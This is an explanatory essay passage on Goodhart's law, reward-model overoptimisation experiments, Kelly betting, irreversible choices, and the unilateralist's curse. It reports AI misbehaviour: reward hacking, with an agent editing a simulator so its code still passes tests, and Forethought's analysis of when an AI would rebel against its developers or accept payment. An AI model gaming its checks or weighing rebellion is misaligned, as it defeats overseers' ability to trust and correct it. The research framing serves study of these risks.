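A simplified version of the proof shows where the division by p comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, the rest are unsafe, and all of them are sorted at random into a million groups. Only one group is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which when she writes the objective. The agent will find out and bring about the highest-scoring outcome in that group. If the objective contains no information about the group, this outcome has a 1% chance of being safe. Raising the chance to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one group doesn't help with the others, so the designer has to supply at least 2.33 bits for each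 of the million groups. She can't reduce the total by doing well on some groups and badly on others, because each equal increase in the chance of safety takes more bits than the last.

A total of 2.3 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. But one comparison between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied on comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is far higher. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing a single outcome could take terabytes and that the designer would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their formula gives such totals only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare, because D rises very slowly as the baseline term B shrinks. Cutting B from 0.01 to one in a million raises D only from 2.3 to 9 bits.

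Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law". However little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some limited strength of optimisation together give a higher expected value than the best uninformed agent achieves. The agent starts from a mix of the best uninformed policies (courses of action) and incurs a penalty for moving away from it. The result requires only that some of these policies can turn out better than others. The three answers above show the same pattern, since keeping the best of four is better than either taking the first answer or keeping the best of 1,000. However, the theorem does not give the right strength, and it guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. The gain may be tiny, and if the designer already has a bad proxy, optimising it might not help at any strength.

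### What the bound depends on

The assumption that raises the bound most is that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. In practice, people generalise, so someone who learns that a blackout in March is bad can infer that one in April would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known clusters, all outcomes in a cluster have the same value, and p is the attainability of a whole cluster. They argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

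That is plausible for small clusters but much less plausible for large ones. If a cluster contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63%. The bound then falls from 2.3 million bits to fewer than four. Even if that chance were only 10%, the bound would be 23 bits. So the argument for catastrophe depends on good outcomes being scattered across a great many small clusters. If "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" describes a single large cluster, the theorem is no obstacle to achieving it. Marklund and colleagues can reply that a capable agent will find outcomes that fit any short description and are still terrible. In their example, an agent that has to reduce power cuts loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the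 tests. Nobody has measured which view is closer to the truth.

They also assume that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns anything about its environment. If she could wait to see which group of outcomes was attainable, the simplified problem would take 2.33 bits instead of 2.3 million. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and list feedback during operation and questions from the agent as ways to reduce the burden. These help only if the agent accepts correction and its mistakes happen slowly enough for someone to correct them.

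The theorem's agent knows its environment and finds the best policy in it, which no real decision-maker does. Real systems are therefore less exposed to the danger, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to competence. The theorem also assumes, less obviously, that what people value is independent of what is attainable. But human tastes developed among things that can happen, and a designer who knows this can concentrate on likely outcomes.

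The bound is also easier to meet if the proxy starts with some information about what people want. A reward model built on top of a language model has already been trained on a large amount of human writing, which surely contains more than 2.3 million bits of such information. This does not show that enough of that information ends up in the scores, and the bound is only a minimum, so meeting it would not make a proxy safe.

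### Proxies that pass every test

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, assume much less and prove a weaker result. In their model, researchers check that an agent's values agree with human values within some tolerance, and then let it optimise without limit. They ask whether the check could be passed by a catastrophic proxy, meaning one that drives human value to its minimum as optimisation increases, whatever method the optimiser uses.

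In one example an agent controls two railway switches, with a train approaching each. People value the four possible settings as follows, and the agent disagrees about only one of them:

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

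Twenty switches would have about a million possible settings, and an agent could agree with people about all but one of them and still aim for a crash. Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people consider no state perfect, only exact agreement rules this out. In a continuous world, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows some disagreement, however strict the test is. Cross and colleagues construct such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to the true values at the worst state.

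The last model is less artificial. The agent cares about everything people care about but trades the attributes off differently. A restaurant manager might want a balance between the number of meals served and how much customers enjoy them. An agent that values both but gives more weight to the number of meals could serve as many as possible with no regard for enjoyment. The agent never wastes resources, meaning that it never chooses a state where it could improve one attribute without reducing another. But if people consider some non-wasteful state terrible, some way of trading off the same attributes would lead the agent to it.

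Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, and they don't estimate how often training would produce one. They call the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural", and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers every proxy with too little information, but only under their independence assumptions. Neither paper gives a probability of catastrophe.

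A thin spike is also hard to find without a very powerful search. If it covers a millionth of the states, someone who draws 1,000 states at random and keeps the highest-scoring one will find it in about one of every 1,000 such searches. Cross and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the top fraction of options. A system that can calculate where its score is highest can go straight to the spike, however thin it is.

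### Experiments with learned reward models

The best measurements of Goodhart's law come from language models. Developers want answers that people prefer, but human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so they train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would choose. They then optimise the language model for a high score from the reward model, which serves as the proxy for human preferences.

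Gao and colleagues needed to measure true value thousands of times, so they replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against the proxies, either by sampling n answers and keeping the one the proxy scored highest, or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers.

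With both methods, the true score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in the true score from keeping the best of n was close to

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Its decline is slow. If the peak came at n = 1,000 and the formula held that far, the gain would not disappear until n reached about 50 billion. For reinforcement learning the best-fitting formula was d(α − β log d).

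Larger proxy models and more training data gave better true scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with a better true score, but its score peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point. Penalising the KL divergence had the same effect on the true score as stopping early.

Independent normal errors can't explain these results, since they would never make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers long after the extra length has stopped helping.

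*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. The decline in quality under stronger optimisation is therefore not limited to methods with a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of responses did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length alone does not explain it.

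*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the most thorough recent experiment on how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers to each. For every proxy they found the n with the highest true score. This peak score rose roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The pattern held when added noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain logarithm fits almost as well.

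According to the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Optimising beyond that point brings no extra benefit in the theory, but it need not do any harm. To prove that their bound is achievable, they use a proxy equal to the expected true value given the data, which is a posterior mean. The true score then levels off instead of falling, as expected from the argument for correct shrinkage. A decline in the true score is a sign that the proxy is not a correct posterior mean.

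### Declines and their exceptions

In other experiments from 2026, the true score fell by very different amounts. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy is a score on a checklist of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 the proxy had risen to 72% and the gap between the two had widened to 44 points, which implies that the true score had fallen to about 28%. On science questions the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

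In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, the true score (accuracy on 84 test questions) fell from the first measurement onwards while the proxy reward rose. Accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. The KL divergence from the original model was still below 0.01, so staying close to that model did not prevent the decline. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the model's answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

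A developer who watches only the average might also miss the problem. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robots trained on scores from a vision model, treats a falling true score and the spread of one kind of failure as two regimes of the same continuum.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy does not have to make the outcome worse. A proxy that is always too high by the same amount still ranks every option correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also describes an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which changing a model's instructions raised the measured match between its explanations and the expected ones from 23% to 80%. The model had learned to copy the wording, and was no more precise at finding defects. The effort was wasted, but no decline was reported.

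Reviewers disagree about how general the rise and fall is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues as allowing for steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites the same analysis as proof that an initial improvement followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods. The normal case shows that this pattern can't be inevitable for every proxy. It is hard to judge from published experiments how often the pattern occurs in practice, because most were designed to study declines, and a training run in which the true score kept improving was less likely to be published.

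In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that a harmful decline is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand. Gao and colleagues' formula is a partial counterexample to the second claim, since it predicted results at 60 times the largest n used to choose it. But they could fit it only because they had a gold model to supply true scores. They also warn that it may fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not. Without an independent measure of true value, a decision-maker sees only the proxy, and in most of these experiments the proxy kept rising long after the outcome had started to get worse.

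## Misestimated odds in all-or-nothing and irreversible bets

Decision-makers often choose how much to stake as well as which option to take. An investor decides what share of her savings to put into one company, and a government decides what share of its energy budget to put into one technology. Misestimating the odds does more damage when the stake is larger, and a risk-neutral maximiser stakes as much as it can on any bet it thinks favourable.

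### Everything or nothing

An even-money bet doubles the stake with probability p and otherwise loses it. If a bettor stakes a fraction f of her wealth W, her expected wealth afterwards is

W × [1 + f(2p − 1)]

For any given p, this is a straight line in f. The line slopes upwards if p is above 0.5, so a risk-neutral bettor stakes everything, and downwards if p is below 0.5, so she stakes nothing. No value of p makes her prefer a partial stake.

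A small error can therefore change her action completely. If her true chance of winning is 49% and she estimates 51%, she stakes everything instead of nothing, and her chance of ruin rises from zero to 51%. The mistake is small by her own standard, because it lowers her expected wealth by only 2%, but it matters much more to anyone who depends on her staying solvent.

Choosing among several bets makes such mistakes more likely. Suppose someone offers her ten bets, each with a true 49% chance of winning, and her estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of three percentage points. At least one bet will look favourable 99% of the time, and she will then stake everything on the one she has overestimated most.

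### Ruin with correct odds

A risk-neutral bettor can also ruin herself without making any error. Suppose she knows she has a 60% chance of winning each even-money bet, and she stakes everything in each of ten rounds. Her expected wealth grows by a factor of 1.2 per round, to 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times what she started with. But she has only a 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6% chance of winning all ten rounds, which would leave her with 1,024 times her starting wealth, and a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing.

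No other plan has higher expected wealth, and better information about the odds would not change her choice. If the result is unacceptable, the problem is that she values money linearly. In the earlier example, ten rounds of staking everything end in ruin about 99.9% of the time whether the true chance is 51% or 49%. The estimation error leads her to play when she should not, but her linear objective makes playing so dangerous.

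### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed a rule for repeated bets that maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. The bettor chooses the fraction f that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth:

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

A decision-maker who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth stakes a fraction f = 2p − 1 of it on an even-money bet, where p is her chance of winning. With a 60% chance, she stakes 20% of her current wealth each round. The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so she stakes everything only if she is certain of winning.

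The table gives median wealth after 100 rounds, as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Share staked each round | True chance 60% | True chance 55% | True chance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 20% | 7.5 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who believes the chance is 60% and follows the rule has a median final wealth of 7.5 times her starting wealth if she is right. If the true chance is 50%, her median is a loss of 87%. At 55%, her median is roughly break-even, although every bet is in her favour. Staking 40% is too much even when the chance really is 60%, because the median is then a loss. Her average wealth would be about 2,200 times the start, but a few very lucky runs account for nearly all of that.

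The Kelly rule assumes that the bettor knows the odds, that the rounds are independent, and that she can play many times and stake any fraction of what she has. It also assumes that she cares about growth or the logarithm of wealth. A risk-neutral bettor doesn't, and she would think a Kelly bettor gives up an enormous expected gain.

An error in the odds still costs a Kelly bettor something, but the cost increases gradually. If the true chance is p and she believes it is q, her growth rate per round falls short of the best possible by

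p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true odds and the believed ones. For small errors it rises with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. But overconfidence near certainty is still disastrous. Someone who believes 99% when the truth is 60% stakes 98% of her wealth each round, and after ten rounds her median wealth is about a hundred-thousandth of what she started with.

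If the bettor is unsure of the odds, she can average her estimates, weighted by her credence in each. With equal credence in 60% and 50%, she should act on 55% and stake 10%. Some gamblers stake half the Kelly fraction as a precaution, which here has the same effect as moving an estimate of 60% halfway towards 50%.

She can also learn from her results, because a Kelly bettor's wealth measures the evidence for her belief. At even money, her final wealth divided by her starting wealth equals the probability of the observed results if she was right, divided by their probability if her chance of winning each bet was 50%. A fall to 0.13 of her starting wealth is therefore evidence of nearly 8 to 1 for 50% over her 60%. If she had first thought 60% and 50% equally likely, she would now give the 60% a probability of only about 11% and stake about 2% of her wealth. A bettor who stakes everything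 has no money left to use whatever she learns from her first loss.

Bettors who share their winnings can afford larger stakes. *Agents which are EU-maximizing as a group are not EU-maximizing individually* considers traders who bet independently but care about the logarithm of their combined wealth. As the group grows, each trader bets more like someone who is risk-neutral. With a 60% chance of winning, each should stake about 38% of their share in a group of two and more than 99% in a group of ten. They should not stake everything, because all ten could lose at once. If all ten rely on the same wrong estimate, though, pooling raises their stakes without improving the estimate.

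### Doubling or losing the Earth

In a January 2022 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen put an extreme version of the bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Cowen first asked whether a Benthamite, someone who judges actions by total happiness, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, "that I feel very strongly about." Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would play and keep on playing.

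Bankman-Fried answered "With one caveat." He assumed that the two Earths would be in "noninteracting universes", since otherwise people might eventually have colonised the second one anyway. He also asked "How do you really know that's what's happening?" but set the question aside to consider the pure hypothetical. Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, as in the St. Petersburg paradox, where a game has an infinite expected payoff but usually pays very little. Bankman-Fried replied, "Well, not necessarily. Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

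He defended continuing, but did not say outright that he would play for ever. After ten rounds the average number of Earths is 1.22, and the chance that any remain is 0.12%. His reply is correct for any fixed number of rounds, since there is always some chance of an enormous success. But a player who never stops is certain to lose everything. Even when the odds are known exactly, a linear maximiser has no best time to stop, because one more round always has a higher expected value.

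If the odds are inexact, the two caveats could determine whether the bet is worth taking. The bet is favourable only if 0.51 × (1 + v) is greater than 1, where v is the value of the second Earth relative to the first. It becomes unfavourable if the second Earth adds less than about 96% of the first one's value, or if there is more than about a 2% chance that the offer is a trick in which everything disappears whatever happens. A utilitarian who cannot rule out errors of this size has a good reason to refuse while remaining risk-neutral.

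A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding FTX's customers, and *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (Confino, 2024) reports that he received a 25-year sentence. According to a reporter's account in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), the judge called him "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". The discussion of pooled traders also suggests that, on some interpretations, he showed where completely risk-neutral maximisation leads. The case is weak evidence for that because, by the same reporter's account, the judge also said that the customer funds were not Bankman-Fried's to use, and someone can take large risks with their own money without defrauding anyone.

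### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

If a round of Cowen's game is lost, nobody survives to revise the odds. Less extreme choices can also be irreversible, and a decision-maker may do better to postpone them. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the development of natural areas that could not be restored afterwards. They showed that even a risk-neutral planner can have a reason to wait if there is a prospect of learning more.

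A planner is deciding whether to build a dam that would permanently flood a valley. Compared with leaving the valley alone, the dam has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Building it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, so if she considers only "build now" and "never build", she will build. But if a year of study would settle whether the dam is worthwhile, and the delay would reduce the value of a good dam from 10 to 9, she could wait and build only if the study favoured it. That plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. Building now is better only if the chance of a good dam is above 10/11, or about 91%.

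Waiting also protects her from some errors. If the true chance is 40% instead of 60%, building at once is worth −2 and waiting is worth 3.6. She waits whichever figure she believes, so the error does no harm. A planner who wrongly believes the chance is 95% builds at once, because she values that at 9 and waiting at only 8.55. Her overconfidence makes her overvalue the dam and undervalue the study that could reveal her error.

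The argument for waiting holds only if useful information will arrive and the option will still be available. Delay can also be irreversible, as when a species will die out unless someone creates a reserve now. And if engineers could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, there would be no reason to wait before building it.

Irreversibility can make a risk-neutral agent more cautious or less. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximise total reward but must stop for good once their budget reaches zero. Stopping early forfeits future rewards, so the agent has a reason to be cautious. But it also has a reason to disregard how large a loss might be, because it cannot lose more than it has.

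In one example, an AI assistant has time for one more answer, and the user will leave if satisfaction, now at 10, falls to zero. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 and a 10% chance of subtracting 20, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of subtracting 100, for an average of 4.5. The assistant counts either loss as only 10, because the conversation ends when satisfaction reaches zero, but the user bears the full loss. The assistant therefore calculates an average of 9 for the detailed answer and 8 for the moderate one, and prefers the detailed answer even though it has the odds exactly right.

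### Does diminishing marginal utility solve the problem?

One reply is that nobody should value resources linearly. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* considers a choice between 1 billion dollars for certain and a 10% chance of 15 billion. Someone who will spend the money on herself should take the certain billion because, as Bernoulli argued, each extra dollar benefits her less the more she has. The argument is weaker for a donor, who can keep finding other people to help. It doesn't apply at all to Cowen's game, where the payoff is value itself rather than a resource that produces value. Anyone who refuses that game at the stated odds must either deny that a second Earth is as good as the first or be averse to risk in value.

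Where the payoffs are resources, a curved utility function does reduce the stakes. Forethought recommends training AI systems towards the function from its 40-dollar example, 1 − e^(−αw), where a larger α makes the agent more risk-averse. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because an agent with this function takes the same gambles however rich it is. At even money it stakes

ln[p/(1 − p)] / (2α)

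With α at 0.01 per dollar, it stakes about 2 dollars when it believes the chance of winning is 51%, about 20 dollars at 60% and about 230 dollars at 99%. The stake no longer jumps from nothing to everything, so mistaking 49% for 51% hardly matters.

Forethought's main case is an AI that could rebel against its developers and whose goals differ from theirs. The AI estimates that it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe's resources, and it expects to get nothing if it fails. If it is risk-neutral, the developers would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation more attractive. With the curved function, $394 is enough, even if the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developers will pay. A few hundred dollars already brings its utility close to the upper limit of 1, so the rest of the universe adds very little.

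Not every utility curve has this effect. Suppose an AI with Kelly's logarithmic utility would keep 1 dollar if its rebellion failed and gain 10^30 dollars if it succeeded. At even odds, it would demand a guaranteed 10^15 dollars not to rebel, because logarithmic utility has no upper limit.

Forethought also derives the payment needed when the prize is arbitrarily large:

payment > (1/α) × ln[P(paid) / (P(paid) − P(success))]

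Both probabilities are the AI's own estimates. With α at 0.01, the smallest sufficient payments in whole dollars are:

| AI's estimate of successful rebellion | AI thinks payment is 51% likely | AI thinks payment is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 12 |
| 50% | 394 | 82 |
| 80% | No payment is enough | 220 |
| 95% | No payment is enough | No payment is enough |

A small difference in estimated odds can again make the choice all-or-nothing. An AI that thinks it has a 51% chance of being paid will cooperate for $394 if it puts its chance of rebelling successfully at 50%, but it will refuse any sum if it puts that chance at 51%. Forethought accepts that a sufficiently confident AI would rebel. It expects less powerful systems to be less confident, since an apparent opportunity might be a test and monitors might be watching. Developers could also make payment seem more likely by building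 a long record of paying.

These are good reasons to expect many systems to cooperate, but an overconfident one might still rebel. Suppose an AI compares 100 plans for rebellion, each with a true 30% chance of success, and its estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. On average, the plan that looks best will seem to have about a 55% chance of success. If the AI thinks payment is only 51% likely, it will usually rebel. The rebellion will probably fail, but it could still do a lot of damage.

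### Training models to be risk-averse

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn this kind of caution. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, they trained a small model on low-stakes gambles and tested it on gambles with much higher stakes. According to Forethought, the learned risk aversion carried over "substantially (though imperfectly)" to astronomically high stakes.

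Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if that description were always in their instructions. The target was the same function with α at 0.01. When they changed the format of the questions, the best character-trained versions of two models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. For the other two models, direct training did as well or better. Some directly trained models put their whole budget into the gamble when they could choose any amount. One character-trained model was too cautious on every question designed to check its degree of risk aversion.

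Most of these tests state the odds, so they show little about how a model would act on its own mistaken estimates. One test question shows why such mistakes matter. The model has 70,000 dollars and must choose between two bets. The first has a 14% chance of losing it all and an 86% chance of gaining 28,000 dollars. The second has a 22% chance of losing it all and a 78% chance of gaining 890,000 dollars. The risk-averse answer is the first, although it gives up about 665,000 dollars in expected money. At these stakes the target function is almost flat above the current balance, so the agent picks the smaller chance of losing everything. If the first option's chance of losing everything were really 23% instead of 14%, it would be worse by the agent's own standard as well as in expected money.

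### Caution with the wrong values

Risk aversion about resources can limit what an agent with bad values tries to take. For example, a risk-averse AI that wants only paperclips may accept a wage and make a few. But its values are still wrong, and strong risk aversion can make some wrong values more dangerous.

The same function that is nearly flat for large gains falls extremely steeply for losses. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI wants blue paperclips as much as it hates red ones. It turns down a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips because of a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. When the alternative is no paperclips at all, the AI would accept the gamble only if that chance were below about two in a billion. Its choice therefore depends on estimating a probability more precisely than anyone could.

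Forethought argues that an AI that cared only about human welfare and was this risk-averse might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good, because it slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent worse fates. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation. The advice would apply to a single optimiser that pursued everyone's welfare without other constraints, if its designers tried to make it safe through this kind of risk aversion.

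In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) reaches a similar result for people who are averse to risk in value itself. In his model, a long happy future has a probability of one in 100,000, and an equally long miserable one, as bad as the other is good, has a probability of one in ten million. A donation that makes extinction slightly less likely makes both futures slightly more likely and raises expected value by the equivalent of about a billion years of extremely happy life.

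A risk-averse decision theory gives more weight to the worst outcomes, so it may recommend a donation that makes extinction *more* likely. With Pettigrew's numbers, this happens once the theory gives each unit of probability of the miserable future about 100 times the weight of a unit of probability of the happy future. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that the underlying view of value, or the consequentialism, must be wrong, but he takes no side. The recommendation also depends on the one-in-ten-million estimate. If the miserable future were ten times less likely, the ratio of weights would have to be about 1,000.

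## One central decision-maker compared with several independent ones

When several people or organisations could make the same decision, the outcome depends on how accurate their estimates are and how they combine them. Depending on the method, a mistake that any one of them would make occasionally can become almost certain or very rare.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives this as an example of the curse, since one person who underestimated the damage was enough to cause it.

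In their model, each of N people wants an initiative to go ahead only if its true value V is positive. Each sees V plus an independent random error with cumulative distribution function F. If V is negative, the chance that at least one of them thinks it is positive and goes ahead is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose an initiative is worth −1, and each person independently estimates its value with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, acting if the estimate is positive. One person deciding alone goes ahead 16% of the time. If any of five people can act, the initiative goes ahead 58% of the time, and if any of twenty can, 97% of the time. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or has biased estimates. As in the optimizer's curse, the problem arises because the highest estimate determines the outcome.

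The opposite problem arises when any member of the group can block an initiative, as when every signatory has to ratify a treaty. The outcome then depends on the lowest estimate. If five members each have a veto, an initiative with a true value of +1 is blocked 58% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would act alone less often, by enough to remove the excess. They could start by sharing their information, but this may be impractical, and people who have the same facts can still disagree. Alternatively, each person could ask what the initiative would be worth if she were the only one in favour. If the true values of such initiatives are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on one above 1. By the same formula, the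 threshold for five people is about 1.13. When all five use it, an initiative worth −1 goes ahead 8% of the time, and one worth +1 fails 5% of the time. But everyone has to know how many others could act and what threshold they are using, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations.

Under a much simpler rule, the tallest person able to act decides on her own estimate and everyone else refrains. This removes the group's bias towards action, because height has nothing to do with optimism. The tallest person can still misjudge the value, so the initiative worth −1 still goes ahead 16% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues don't expect anyone to adopt the rule and prefer deferring to laws and customs that discourage acting alone. The rule is still a useful comparison, because a single optimiser with no special knowledge would do exactly as well.

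If the five people averaged their estimates and acted only if the average was above zero, the harmful initiative would go ahead only 1.3% of the time, because the average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.45.

### Organisations that accept too much or too little

The rules also differ in how many good initiatives they miss.

| Who decides | Initiative worth −1 goes ahead | Initiative worth +1 fails to go ahead |
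|---|---|---|
| Any of five can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One person decides alone | 16% | 16% |
| A majority of five | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| The average of five estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 58% |

Economists have studied this trade-off in organisations since a 1986 paper by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. Csaszar and Eklund (2026) build on that work in *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption*, comparing unanimity with "polyarchy", in which a project goes ahead if any member approves it. If two members each independently have a 50% chance of approving a project, its chance of going ahead is 25% under unanimity and 75% under polyarchy.

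Csaszar and Eklund then calculate what utility function a single person would need in order to make the organisation's choices. Under unanimity, this function is close to the lowest of the members' utilities for each outcome, which makes the organisation more risk-averse. Under polyarchy, it is close to the highest, which makes the organisation more risk-seeking. An organisation can therefore behave recklessly or timidly even when none of its members is reckless or timid.

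Whether one decision-maker does better than several independent ones depends on how many of the initiatives they consider are worthwhile. Suppose nine in ten initiatives are worth −1 and the rest are worth +1. Letting any of five people act then gives an average of −0.42 per initiative considered, compared with −0.06 if one person decides and 0.04 if all five must agree. If nine in ten are worth +1, letting any of the five act gives 0.84, compared with 0.74 if one person decides and 0.38 if all five must agree. Averaging the five estimates is best in both cases, giving 0.09 and 0.89.

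These figures assume that everyone acts on any estimate above zero. People who know that most initiatives are harmful should require a higher estimate before acting, which is another way of using prior knowledge to correct estimates. If they don't, a good choice of decision-making structure partly makes up for it.

### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging works so well in the table because the five errors are independent. Suppose instead that all five people have read the same overoptimistic report, which raises each estimate by the same amount. The next table gives the chance that the initiative worth −1 goes ahead.

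| Shared bias | Any of five can act | One person decides alone | The average of five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 16% | 1.3% |
| +1 | 97% | 50% | 50% |
| +2 | over 99.9% | 84% | 99% |

Averaging is no better than letting one person decide when the bias is +1, and it is worse when the bias is +2. With the larger bias, the average is close to +1, and the higher estimates outweigh the few low ones that might have stopped the initiative. Consulting more people would make the group even more likely to go ahead.

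The same bias does no harm when the initiative is truly worth +1. With a bias of +1, one person rejects it about 2% of the time, and a group of five that averages its estimates almost never does. An overoptimistic group may therefore have a good record as long as most of the proposals it considers are good.

A shared error can also be random, so that it makes everyone too high on some occasions and too low on others. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, study this in teams of AI agents. If each estimate has an average squared error of v, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the average of N estimates has an average squared error of

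v × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

If N estimates each have error variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the error variance of their average approaches ρv as N grows, instead of zero. If ρ is 0.2, the average of 1,000 estimates is about as accurate as the average of five independent ones.

Correlation between the errors also makes it matter less who decides. Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and each still has a standard deviation of 1. The initiative worth −1 then goes ahead 41% of the time if any one of five people can act alone, 16% if one person decides, and 10% if the decision follows the average of the five estimates. With perfect correlation all three figures would be 16%, because the five estimates would always be the same.

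This weakens a common argument for having many AI systems instead of one. Liu and colleagues point out that agents built from the same underlying model, with the same instructions, often fail in the same way. Ten copies of one system may seem independent but be little better than one copy. In their theory, ρ has to be measured in each setting, and they tested the theory mainly in artificial simulations, so their work does not show how strongly the errors of real systems are correlated. Different models trained on similar data could also share errors.

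### What a centre can gain from information

There is a general argument that centralising cannot make decisions worse. If a central decision-maker has all the information that independent ones have, shares their goals and can take any combination of actions open to them, it can always copy what they would have done. Its best option therefore has at least as high an expected value as theirs. It can also combine facts that they would each hold separately, such as two faint warning signs in different regions.

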